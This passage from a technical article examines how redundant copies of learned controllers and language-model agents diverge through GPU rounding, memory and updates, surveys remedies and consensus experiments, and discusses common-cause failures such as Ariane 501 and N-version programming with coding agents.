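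Chips of the same generation can give different results too. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) tested a model that assigns codes from a fixed list to recordings of robot movements. Between 2.5 and 8 percent of 10,240 assignments changed between the A30 and the A100, both from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. In those cases, a replica running on the other chip would have chosen a different code, however small the difference in its arithmetic.

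#### A different manufacturer

Replicas with chips from different manufacturers differ in both circuits and software libraries. Zhu and colleagues tested two NVIDIA chips and AMD's MI300X and found about the same total rounding error on each. But getting the AMD chip to produce the same bits as an NVIDIA chip is harder. Cooper and colleagues call exact agreement between different manufacturers' chips an open problem.

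vLLM now offers its batch-invariant mode on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. However, it does not promise that different manufacturers' chips will match one another.

### Evidence from embedded computers

Most of these measurements come from language models in data centres, and the robot tests used workstation or data-centre GPUs. The smaller, embedded computers built into vehicles and robots use the same kind of arithmetic, but the model is often prepared for them with different software.

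Many NVIDIA systems use TensorRT, which converts a trained network into an *engine*, a file of instructions for a particular chip. While building the engine, TensorRT times several kernels for each operation and keeps the fastest. If two are almost equally fast, random variation in the timing can decide which one it keeps. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* therefore warns that separate builds of the same model typically do not give bit-identical results.

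If engineers build a TensorRT engine separately on each of three onboard computers, they may get three slightly different controllers, even if the computers and weights are identical. They can avoid this by building the engine once and copying it to all the replicas, or by saving the timing results from one build and reusing them in the others.

There is little published evidence from embedded hardware, and it is fairly old. *Demystifying TensorRT* (Shafi, Rai and colleagues, 2021) studied the software on NVIDIA's embedded devices and found unexpected non-deterministic behaviour. In *Deterministic TensorRT optimization*, a thread on NVIDIA's support forum, domagoj.krivosic described building the same model twice on a DRIVE AGX, a computer for self-driving cars, and getting files of different sizes. The reply was that any one of these built files, called an engine, should give the same output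 for the same input. Neither source measures how often a current driving model would choose a different action.

### Remedies that give identical bits

Several methods published in 2026 make results repeatable by fixing either the shape of the input, the order of the sums, or the output after the model has generated it.

BlockLock, the method of Qi and colleagues, keeps the input shape constant by giving the protected request a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size and padding any unused space. The ordinary kernels then add numbers in the same order whatever the other requests contain. Repeated runs matched exactly in all of the tests, while 52.59 percent of pairs matched under ordinary batching.

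BlockLock added 0.5 to 0.8 percent to the running time in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and 5.4 to 6.9 percent in vLLM. Padding can add more when requests have very uneven lengths, and it added 43.5 percent in one group of four. An onboard controller with a fixed input size would already have most of BlockLock's benefit. The guarantee applies only to one combination of chip, software and batch size.

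*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lets the model generate tokens with fast kernels and checks them afterwards. The check recalculates a fixed number of tokens together, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the program keeps the tokens before it, replaces it with the checked token and generates the rest again. It also replaces the model's stored memory with the values from the check, since small differences there could change later tokens.

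Even when every request needed repeatable output, LLM-42 recomputed at most 10.97 percent of tokens. The method suits a chat server better than a controller with a deadline, because it holds back each token until the check has finished, and a failed check takes extra time. A controller's designers would have to allow for the slowest case in every cycle. The guarantee of repeatable output covers only one type of chip.

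ReproFuse, from Cooper and colleagues, also works across different chips. It replaces the kernels for a network's linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the calculation. The new kernels avoid the matrix circuits that differ between chip generations and use only basic 32-bit operations, for which an international standard specifies the exact result. They also split each sum in a way that depends only on the size of the problem, and combine the parts in a fixed order.

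The linear layers gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases. The complete models did not quite match, because ReproFuse leaves attention and some smaller operations unchanged. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, all three chips produced the same text. In the other, one token out of 381,426 differed.

A voter that compared the chosen tokens would therefore have raised almost no false alarms. But comparing the scores bit by bit would have raised false alarms at most positions, because the gap between the top two scores was identical on the H100 and the other chips only 9.6 percent of the time.

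*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes another way to fix the arithmetic, a library called RepDL that controls both rounding and the order of operations to keep results identical across machines. It also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model batch-invariant and deterministic throughout. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims that this reduced speed very little, so the large slowdowns in earlier tests may be partly due to unoptimised kernels.

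### Remedies that make changed answers rare

Higher precision reduces the rounding differences but doesn't make the results identical bit for bit. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* proposes LayerCast, a method that stores a model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. The 32-bit calculation is slow because a GPU's fastest circuits are designed for shorter numbers.

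HEAL, from Zhu and colleagues, gets most of the benefit while using those circuits. It splits each number into a main part and a small remainder, each 16 bits long, multiplies each part separately and adds the results. For attention, it stores numbers as scaled 16-bit integers, which use the available digits more efficiently.

The researchers tested HEAL on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems and counted how often the answer differed from a reference calculated in full 32-bit arithmetic on an H100. BF16 changed 8 to 16.5 percent of answers, depending on the model, while HEAL changed 0.06 to 0.10 percent. Full 32-bit arithmetic on the different chips changed at most 0.01 percent.

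Zhu and colleagues argue that a system doesn't need to produce identical bits on every computer if its errors stay below the level at which answers start to change. Their results support this as a practical target for answering questions, but not as a guarantee. The measurements by Cooper and colleagues explain why a few answers still change, since some gaps between competing answers are smaller than any given error. A voter that checks thousands of decisions an hour will eventually encounter a gap that small.

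The table compares the remedies. The costs come from different models and tests, so they are only a rough guide.

| Remedy | Identical bits? | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes, on one type of chip | 42 seconds instead of 26 | Thinking Machines |
| BlockLock | Yes, with fixed chip, software and batch size | 0.5–0.8% more time in PyTorch, 5.4–6.9% in vLLM | Qi and colleagues |
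| LLM-42 | Yes, for checked output on one type of chip | Up to 10.97% of tokens recomputed, plus the checks | Gond and colleagues |
| ReproFuse | Linear layers only, on three types of NVIDIA chip | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Cooper and colleagues |
| HEAL | No, but changed answers are rare | 70–120% more time per token | Zhu and colleagues |
| Full 32-bit arithmetic with LayerCast | No, but changed answers are very rare | 4.2–13.1 times as long per token | Zhu and colleagues |

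Batch-invariant kernels caused larger slowdowns in some later tests. Gond and colleagues found that they reduced the throughput of SGLang, another program for running language models, by 24 to 36 percent. In a test where only one of 11 requests needed repeatable output, throughput fell by 56 percent because all 11 had to use the slower kernels. In Qi and colleagues' tests, vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the running time.

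Such delays could make a method too slow for a vehicle. A controller that makes 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each. If its model takes 25 milliseconds in BF16 and the same ratios apply, HEAL would take between 42.5 and 55 milliseconds, and full 32-bit arithmetic between 105 and 328. If a method took more than 50 milliseconds, the designers would need a faster chip, a smaller model or fewer decisions per second.

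### Dissimilar hardware and exact comparison

Using different types of chip in different replicas protects against a defect in one type, but outputs from different chips are the hardest to compare exactly. A redundant set can fairly easily have dissimilar hardware or exact comparison, but it is difficult to have both. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable AI results, concludes that deterministic inference requires a single chip architecture.

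One solution is to use identical chips in the redundant set and a different chip in the backup. Orion does this with its conventional software and doesn't need to compare its backup with the primary bit by bit. The same arrangement would suit a learned controller, since identical chips can produce identical bits with little overhead. A defect common to those chips could still disable every replica or, worse, make them all produce the same wrong output, which the comparison would miss.

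Another solution is to use different chips and have the voter check that their scores agree within a tolerance, as it can with action probabilities, before it chooses one action for the whole set. The tolerance has to cover the largest difference expected between healthy replicas, which may be far above the median difference of 0.063 in Cooper and colleagues' BF16 tests. A fault that changes the scores by less than the tolerance will go unnoticed, but it can change which of two actions is chosen only when the model rated them almost equally.

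Higher precision helps more when scores are compared within a tolerance than when they must match exactly. If it makes scores from healthy replicas agree a thousand times more closely, the designer can narrow the tolerance by a similar factor and catch much smaller faults.

Designers could also make different chips perform the same arithmetic, as ReproFuse does for linear layers. Or they could use integer arithmetic, since integers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. A network that uses integers throughout could in principle give identical results on any chip. But many integer models convert back to floating point between layers, and the only unrepeatable kernels Cankaya found were doing such a conversion.

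Identical arithmetic would also bring back part of the common-cause problem. If every chip runs the same specially written kernels, a mistake in those kernels affects all the replicas, although they would still be protected against a defect in one manufacturer's circuits.

Cankaya's emulator, which runs on an ordinary processor, exactly reproduced the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU in tests of a small language model's main components. It would be far too slow for a control loop, but after a flight or a drive, engineers could use such an emulator to rerun the calculation behind a recorded miscomparison and find out whether the chip had made an error or had only rounded differently.

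## How small differences grow through memory, feedback and updates

A rounding difference that does not change the chosen action has no lasting effect if the controller makes each decision from scratch. But many learned controllers reuse information from earlier steps. A recurrent network feeds a list of internal numbers, its *recurrent state*, back into itself at each step. A language model uses its stored context, which includes its own earlier output. Other controllers keep a running estimate, such as the speed of the car ahead, or a plan for the next few seconds. Because this information is part of each replica's input, two replicas that differ at one step have different inputs at the next, even if their sensor readings are identical.

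### When differences grow and when they die out

Suppose the difference *d* between two replicas' states grows by a fifth at every step:

*d* → 1.2*d*

A difference of 10⁻⁶ that grows by 20% at each step passes 0.01 after 51 steps, or about two and a half seconds at 20 decisions a second. Higher precision helps little, because making the initial difference a thousand times smaller delays this by only 38 steps, or less than two seconds.

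If the difference instead shrinks by a fifth at every step, it soon becomes negligible. Even if each step adds a new rounding difference *r*, the recurrence *d* → 0.8*d* + *r* settles at 5*r*. The replicas then never match exactly, but a small tolerance covers the gap for as long as they run.

The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast a small difference grows or shrinks. It is the average logarithm of the growth factor per step, about 0.18 in the first example and −0.22 in the second. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) applies it to recurrent networks, where small differences grow exponentially if the largest exponent is positive and shrink toward zero if it is negative. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024) proves that small changes to the state of Mamba, a recurrent design for language models, do not grow exponentially. The theorem still allows differences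 to persist and add up. If every step added 10⁻⁶ in the same direction and nothing shrank, the total would reach 0.01 after 10,000 steps, or a little over eight minutes.

When a model chooses from a list, small differences between replicas can grow for a while without changing the choice. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked pairs of language-model runs that began almost identically. Typically, the internal difference grew until one token changed, and the two texts then diverged quickly, though about a tenth of the pairs followed other patterns. A voter that compares only the chosen actions would detect no disagreement until the first change. Also comparing the scores that the replicas give each option would provide some warning.

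One changed token can decide whether a task succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts at software repairs by *agents*, programs in which a language model repeatedly uses tools and reads the results. With one model, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens matched. One run then searched a single file, put its correction in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. One agent succeeded in at least one of five attempts on 52.9 percent of tasks, but in all five on only 15.5 percent.

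### One vehicle and several plans

A controller's actions change what its sensors measure next, and this feedback can also amplify small differences. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained controllers for simulated robots with three learning methods. Changing a walking robot's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps. In standing, walking and running tasks, all three methods produced positive exponents, meaning that small differences grew. In simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three produced negative ones. Penalising the growth of differences during training reduced it in one method.

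These experiments compared separate robots, each run by its own controller. Replicas in a redundant set share one vehicle, so they all measure the same result at the next step, whichever replica's action the vehicle carried out. These shared measurements help the replicas' running estimates converge again, but they do much less to bring their plans back into agreement, because no sensor measures a plan.

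Suppose a van has stopped ahead of a car. Replica A plans to overtake it, replica B plans to brake behind it, and the voter chooses A's action. The car moves out, but B still holds a plan for braking. If B predicts the car's speed from its own command to slow by 3 metres a second every second, its prediction is 3 metres a second too low after one second. B might then report a brake fault, although the brakes never received its command.

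The voter therefore has to send the chosen action back to every replica, and each replica has to store that action in place of its own proposal. B also has to replace its plan, or it may propose braking again halfway through the overtaking manoeuvre. Training has to include such cases, because a network that has only seen its own proposals carried out may respond badly when its history contains an action it did not propose.

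Designers of conventional systems have dealt with a similar problem. NASA's F-8 research aircraft carried an experimental backup program called REBUS. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) reports that REBUS started from the sensor readings and the existing commands to the control surfaces, which reflected what the aircraft was actually doing.

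### Bringing the replicas back together

Replicas can exchange their states at regular intervals. If differences grow by a factor *g* at each step, a first difference *d* reaches a limit *L* after

*n* = ln(*L*/*d*) / ln *g*

steps, so the exchange has to happen sooner than that. In the first example, exchanging states every 20 steps would keep a difference of 10⁻⁶ below 0.00004.

Exchanging states can also spread corruption to healthy replicas. If every replica copies a leader whose memory is damaged, they all share the damage and the voter detects no disagreement. Averaging the copies spreads part of the error, and taking the median of each value separately can mix different plans, as it can with steering and braking commands. Choosing one complete state that is close to the others avoids both problems. The replicas should also compare their states before the exchange, because overwriting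 them erases the evidence of a fault.

Another remedy is to restart every replica from a common snapshot (a stored copy of an earlier state) and replay the inputs received since then. This removes any corruption that arose after the snapshot was taken but copies any earlier corruption into every replica, so designers may want to keep several snapshots of different ages.

At 20 decisions a second, restoring a snapshot that is 10 seconds old leaves 200 inputs to replay. If the model needs 25 milliseconds for each, it processes 40 a second while 20 new ones arrive, so it takes 10 seconds to catch up. A moving car can't wait that long for all its replicas. Restarting one replica at a time avoids that wait, and the restarted replica can take the current state from the others, much as an Orion module does when it rejoins. The F-8's primary computers could restart automatically after a power interruption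 or a failed self-test, as Regenie and colleagues describe.

Designers can also let the states differ and compare only decisions at fixed points. For example, the replicas might vote once a second on whether to overtake or brake, and all adopt the result. A corrupted state then stays within one replica, but nothing repairs it, and it may go unnoticed until it changes a decision. The replicas also need to reach each decision point with the same inputs. Regenie and colleagues explain that flight computers without synchronised timing need wider tolerances, because each may be at a different point in its program.

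A controller without memory avoids most of these problems. It can still take a fixed window of recent sensor readings and executed actions as its input. With a two-second window, a corrupted reading disappears from the input after two seconds, although damage to the network's weights remains. But the input also no longer shows a pedestrian who walked behind a parked van three seconds ago. A conventional program could keep a list of such pedestrians and pass it to the network. Engineers can make that program deterministic and compare its lists exactly, which is much harder with a recurrent state.

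### Models that change in service

In *online learning*, a controller keeps changing its own weights after installation, so the weights become another kind of memory. Replicas that learn from the same examples in a different order, or round the calculations differently, end up with different weights. A replica can also learn the wrong lesson when the system doesn't take the action it proposed. If replica B proposes braking but the car overtakes successfully, B may learn that braking worked, unless its training data records the executed action.

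Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Wang and colleagues about the total reward a controller earns when later rewards count for less. If differences grow faster than a certain rate, this total no longer varies smoothly with the controller's weights, and even a single small update can change it substantially. When each step's reward counts 1 percent less than the one before, that rate is only about 1 percent per step.

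Replicas that learn separately could exchange weights, but one bad update could then affect all of them. It is simpler to train one copy away from the vehicle, test it and install the same frozen weights on every replica. The replicas then behave like any other set of identical models until the next version arrives.

Operators of conventional computer services often update one machine at a time, so that a bad version affects only part of the system. In a redundant set, such staggered updates can cause miscomparisons without a hardware fault. Suppose an old version brakes for a pedestrian at 30 metres and a retrained one at 40. When the pedestrian is 35 metres away, the two versions give different commands. In a set of three, the voter will mark the first updated replica as faulty, even if its decision is better. After the second update, it will mark the last old replica instead. A set of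 four with two replicas on each version has no majority.

The versions may not be able to exchange states either. Training determines what the numbers in a recurrent state represent, and retraining can change this, so the new network may not be able to use a state from the old one. A safer procedure is to load the new version on every replica while the vehicle is parked, check that the files match, and start all the replicas from a fresh state. Engineers can first run the new version on a separate computer that has no vote and record where its decisions differ from the old version's. However, updating all the replicas at once means that a bad version affects all of them.

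### Replicating an agent

Many online services use *state machine replication* to keep running when computers fail. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a command and the current state uniquely determine the next state and the response. Replicas that start in the same state and process the same commands in the same order therefore stay identical. The order can change the result. If an account holds £100, depositing £100 and then adding 10 percent interest gives £220, while adding the interest first gives £210. The replicas settle the order with a *consensus protocol*, a fixed procedure for agreeing on one proposal.

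A language-model agent doesn't fit this definition, because the same command and state can lead to different responses. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) points out that state machine replication also assumes each replica has its own complete copy of the state, whereas an agent acts on outside systems that it can't copy. If three replicas each carried out an instruction to pay a bill, the supplier would receive three payments.

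LogAct, a system from Meta, runs one agent and records each step in a shared log. When the model proposes an action, the program logs it before anything happens. Separate checkers vote on the action, and another component carries it out only if enough approve. If the computer fails, a standby reads the log and takes over. The log may not show how far an interrupted action got, so the standby uses the model to inspect the outside system and then finish or undo the action. LogAct can't guarantee that this always restores a clean state.

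*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a related method that records the model's reply once and reuses it whenever the program replays the log. The replay is then exact, although running the model again might give a different answer. As with a leader that samples for its followers, copying a reply keeps the replicas consistent but doesn't check whether the reply was right.

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, July 2026) proposes dropping the requirement that replicas have completely identical states. It divides each replica's state into two parts. The first is a log of evidence, such as measurements and the results of actions, which must be identical on every replica. The second contains the conclusions, summaries and plans that the model draws from the evidence, called beliefs. These can differ in wording and detail as long as they are compatible, for example if they permit the same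 safety-critical actions. A majority of the replicas must approve an action before it happens, and the replicas check afterwards that their beliefs are still compatible.

This gives up the guarantee that healthy replicas are the same at every step. In its place, He and Yu prove a limit on the average distance between two replicas' beliefs. Suppose each exchange of conclusions multiplies the distance by a factor *c* below 1, and errors add *e* on average. The expected distance after *t* steps is then at most

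*c*ᵗ*d*₀ + *e*(1 − *c*ᵗ)/(1 − *c*),

where *d*₀ is the starting distance. With *c* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.02, the limit settles at 0.1. It is the same calculation as for the shrinking difference above, but applied to an average. A limit that holds with 99 percent probability would be 100 times larger.

The proof depends on *c* being below 1. He and Yu call this a strong assumption and warn that language models don't generally satisfy it. They expect it to hold only with strict rules for checking conclusions and resolving contradictions. Without such rules, an exchange could move the replicas further apart.

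Exchanging conclusions can also spread a false one. In He and Yu's example, a network fault leads an agent to conclude that a working database has crashed, so it shuts the database down. Restarting the database isn't enough, because the agent still believes the database has crashed and shuts it down again. Their system records which evidence and earlier conclusions support each new one. Once someone or something identifies the false premise, the system removes it along with everything derived from it, then tries to rebuild any conclusion that had other support. This doesn't help if the evidence log gives every replica the same wrong measurement.

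He and Yu simulated five replicas, running three different language models, that managed 100 small cloud services. Removing false conclusions reduced repeated mistakes from 6.4 to 0.15 per fault. This result came from a single run, and they present it only as a sign that the method is feasible. When checking for contradictions required a language model, it took 380 milliseconds, which is more than seven control cycles for a vehicle that makes 20 decisions a second.

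### Experiments on reaching agreement

Agents could also try to settle their differences by exchanging messages. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and up to 50 rounds to agree on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer its own starting number. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 percent of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3 percent. Most failures were timeouts. Mentioning in the instructions that some agents might be malicious reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent, although all the agents were honest.

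*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a harder task, in which thirty-six agents had to agree on red or blue, but half would earn more from one colour and half from the other. Each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. The strongest model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, was less stubborn than the others and followed the majority of its neighbours more closely. Even so, its agents never reached agreement when the network consisted of nine tight groups and they couldn't send messages.

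| Experiment | Model | Agents | Runs that reached agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4, 8 or 16 | 15.8% |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 4, 8 or 16 | 67.4% |
| Jones and colleagues | Six open models | 36 | 7.6% |
| Jones and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6-sol | 36 | 71% |
| Anand and Pappas, no filter | Llama-3.2-3B | 15 honest, 2 disruptive | 0–80%, depending on the test settings |
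| Anand and Pappas, with filter | Llama-3.2-3B | 15 honest, 2 disruptive | 100% |

The large gap between models suggests that results from small open models are weak evidence about stronger ones. Jones and colleagues tested ChatGPT under fewer conditions, so its rate isn't directly comparable with that of the open models. Copies of one controller have no competing rewards, so their task is more like the one Berdoz and colleagues set. But a vehicle would need a success rate far above any of the unfiltered results.

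In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had fifteen honest agents try to agree on a number while others tried to stop them. In theory, a suitable method can withstand up to seven disruptive agents in such a group, but the language models often failed with only two. Their success rate also varied widely between sets of ten trials. Anand and Pappas found that a simple filter from classical consensus theory could restore agreement.

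The filter sorts the numbers each agent receives, removes the highest and lowest few, and passes the rest to the model. If the numbers are 0, 20, 21, 22 and 50 and the filter removes one from each end, the model receives 20, 21 and 22. With two disruptive agents present, the honest agents using the filter agreed in every trial at all three temperatures tested. Even when every agent was honest, removing six numbers from each end raised the success rate from 60 to 100 percent, because the few that remained were close together.

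The disruptive agents in these tests proposed numbers towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes them. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer opponent might get past the filter by proposing numbers among those of the honest agents. The filter also only works on values it can sort, so it could help replicas agree on a speed but not on whether to overtake or brake. The replicas may not need the language model to agree on a speed. Once they all hold the same list of proposals, an ordinary program on each can take the middle value and get the same answer.

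## Errors that every copy makes at once

Shared random numbers, identical arithmetic and synchronised memory help healthy replicas produce the same output, but that output can still be wrong. If a driving model classifies an overturned lorry as open road, identical copies all issue the same command to drive on, and the voter passes it to the actuators.

Letting the copies sample independently hardly helps. If the model gives the wrong action a probability of 0.9, a majority of three copies chooses it 97.2 percent of the time, so voting makes the error more likely. Agreement between copies is good evidence that the hardware is healthy but very weak evidence that the decision is right, because every copy would probably make the same mistake.

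### The loss of Ariane 501

Conventional software can fail in the same way. On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a standby for the other.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a single conversion in the software that both of its inertial reference units ran. The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, the rocket the software was written for. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped in the next 72-millisecond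 cycle for the same reason. The flight computer then had no unit to switch to. It misread the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The calculation that failed aligned the units before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight only because Ariane 4 had needed it to restart a countdown after a short hold. Engineers had earlier found seven variables whose conversion could cause an error. They protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed the other three could not grow too large. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory.

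Ariane's units did not vote, but adding a third identical unit and a vote would not have saved the rocket, because the third unit would have received the same measurements and stopped too.

The board blamed the shutdown on the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Fail-silent design stops a unit that has a broken part and uses the other, which makes sense for such failures. Here it shut down two units with no broken parts. The board thought they could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation, and ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor should ever stop sending best-effort data. If sensors follow that rule, a receiver can no longer trust all the data it gets.

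### The arithmetic of shared failures

Engineers often estimate the effect of common-cause failures with a single number, *β*, the share of one unit's failures that also hit the other unit. If each unit fails with a small probability *p*, the probability that both fail is about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

If each of two copies fails with probability *p* = 10⁻³, and a fraction *β* = 0.1 of those failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is *βp* = 10⁻⁴. The probability that separate failures coincide is less than 10⁻⁶. The total probability that both copies fail is therefore about a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying their individual failure probabilities would give.

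| *β* | Probability that both units fail | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | None |

Even if only one failure in a thousand is shared, the benefit of the second unit falls by half. Adding more units helps little. If one failure in ten is shared (*β* = 0.1), a third unit lowers the probability of all the units failing by less than 1 percent.

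For identical copies of a learned controller, *β*, the fraction of failures that affect every copy at once, could be close to 1. Suppose a computer breaks down once in 100,000 hours, and the model running on it makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 hours. About 99 percent of failures are then the model's mistakes, which every identical copy makes, so a second computer running the same model would prevent only the other 1 percent.

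### Separately written programs

*N-version programming* is meant to lower *β* by having several teams write separate programs from one specification and combining the programs' outputs by vote. Researchers proposed it in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). It has been rare outside safety-critical systems, partly because *N* programs cost about *N* times as much as one.

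In the best-known test of the idea, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the program, which reads a set of radar points and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs.

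Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the individual versions were very reliable, but that several failed on the same input far more often than independent failures would explain. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of misstating what the experiment had done.

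Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on any hard input and never fails on the rest. One program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 10,000. This matches the result for *β* = 0.1 above, even though these programs share no code or authors.

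More generally, let *θ* be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two such programs fail together with a probability equal to the average of *θ*² over all inputs:

mean(*θ*²) = (mean *θ*)² + variance(*θ*).

The probability that two programs both fail on an input equals the figure for independent failures plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee made an argument of this kind in 1985.

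Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates aircraft need. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run them for more than a billion hours, or over 114,000 years on one test bench.

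### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with agents that write and test software. They combined 23 models from five agent systems with three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. The 48 that passed the same kind of 200-case test were then run on a million random inputs.

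Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The main cause was a geometry mistake. The program had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many versions calculated the circle through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agent systems.

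The published counts suggest that two groups of versions caused all the shared failures. The numbers fit exactly if 16 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and no others, two more failed on those inputs and many others, and a separate pair both failed on 10 other inputs. The versions in the larger group failed together even when they differed in language or agent system.

#### What three-version voting gained

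Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419.

If the versions had failed independently, the 115 expected coincidences, spread over 1,128 pairs of versions, would have come to about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would have failed on about 0.3 inputs on average. The actual average was about 400 times as high because the versions shared mistakes.

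Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 groups had no failures. This is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems, because 27 of the 48 versions never failed on their own, and a group with at least two of those versions always has a correct majority. There are 10,296 such groups. The other 1,548 failure-free groups had no failures because their versions failed on different inputs. They make up 22 percent of the 7,000 groups in which the majority could have been wrong.

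Choosing one good version could have worked better than voting, because none of the 11 versions from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. However, a designer would not have known this before running the million tests.

#### Results on other programming problems

In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 contest-style problems from twelve models in five languages and kept only those that passed three basic tests. A single solution was fully correct 88 percent of the time. Voting among three solutions raised this to 90 percent, and voting among five raised it to 91 percent. These gains were 43 to 44 percent of the improvement that voting would have achieved if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, the figure was less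 than 30 percent.

Asking a model to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, barely changed how often the solutions failed together. Their failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, where a designer would most want the other versions to be right.

In both studies, language models wrote ordinary programs that then ran without any AI. Each program had an exact specification, so the researchers could check every answer. A learned controller has no such specification for what counts as open road. Copying its weights also copies every mistake it has learned. The two studies are good evidence about design diversity, but they don't measure how often two driving models fail together.

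### Different learned models

*N-version machine learning* applies the same idea to trained models. Designers can vary the type of network, the training data or the inputs, and then combine the results.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors among object detectors, which are programs that find vehicles, people and other objects in images. They drove a simulated car through a virtual town, recorded 2,000 images from each of five cameras, and ran the detectors on them. For each image, they calculated the share of objects that every detector got wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections, then averaged the shares over all the images.

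| Detectors | All wrong | All right | Some right, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% | 80.6% | – |
| Three versions of YOLO, one camera | 13.1% | 73.3% | 13.6% |
| YOLOv8n with three cameras | 13.3% | 73.9% | 12.8% |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD, one camera | 5.4% | 64.1% | 30.5% |

Three versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors with similar designs, were all wrong on the same 13.1 percent of objects. Three independent detectors with the error rate of YOLOv8n would all be wrong on only about 0.7 percent. Giving one model the views from three cameras, 30 centimetres apart, had almost the same effect as using three versions of YOLO. Three detectors with very different designs were all wrong on only 5.4 percent.

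No voting rule can recover the right answer for an object that all the detectors get wrong, so these figures are the lowest error rates that voting could achieve. A majority vote of three detectors also fails when two of them make the same error. With majority voting, none of the 35 possible groups of three scored higher than RetinaNet, the best single detector. The best group scored 0.571 on the standard measure of detection accuracy, and RetinaNet scored 0.588, though a vote of four models did reach 0.609. These results come from one simulated town.

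The three unlike detectors gave a mixture of right and wrong answers for 30.5 percent of objects (last column of the table), more than twice the figure for the three versions of YOLO. Using unlike detectors helps catch wrong decisions, but they disagree so often that a miscomparison is nearly useless as a sign of broken hardware.

### Attacks that fool several models

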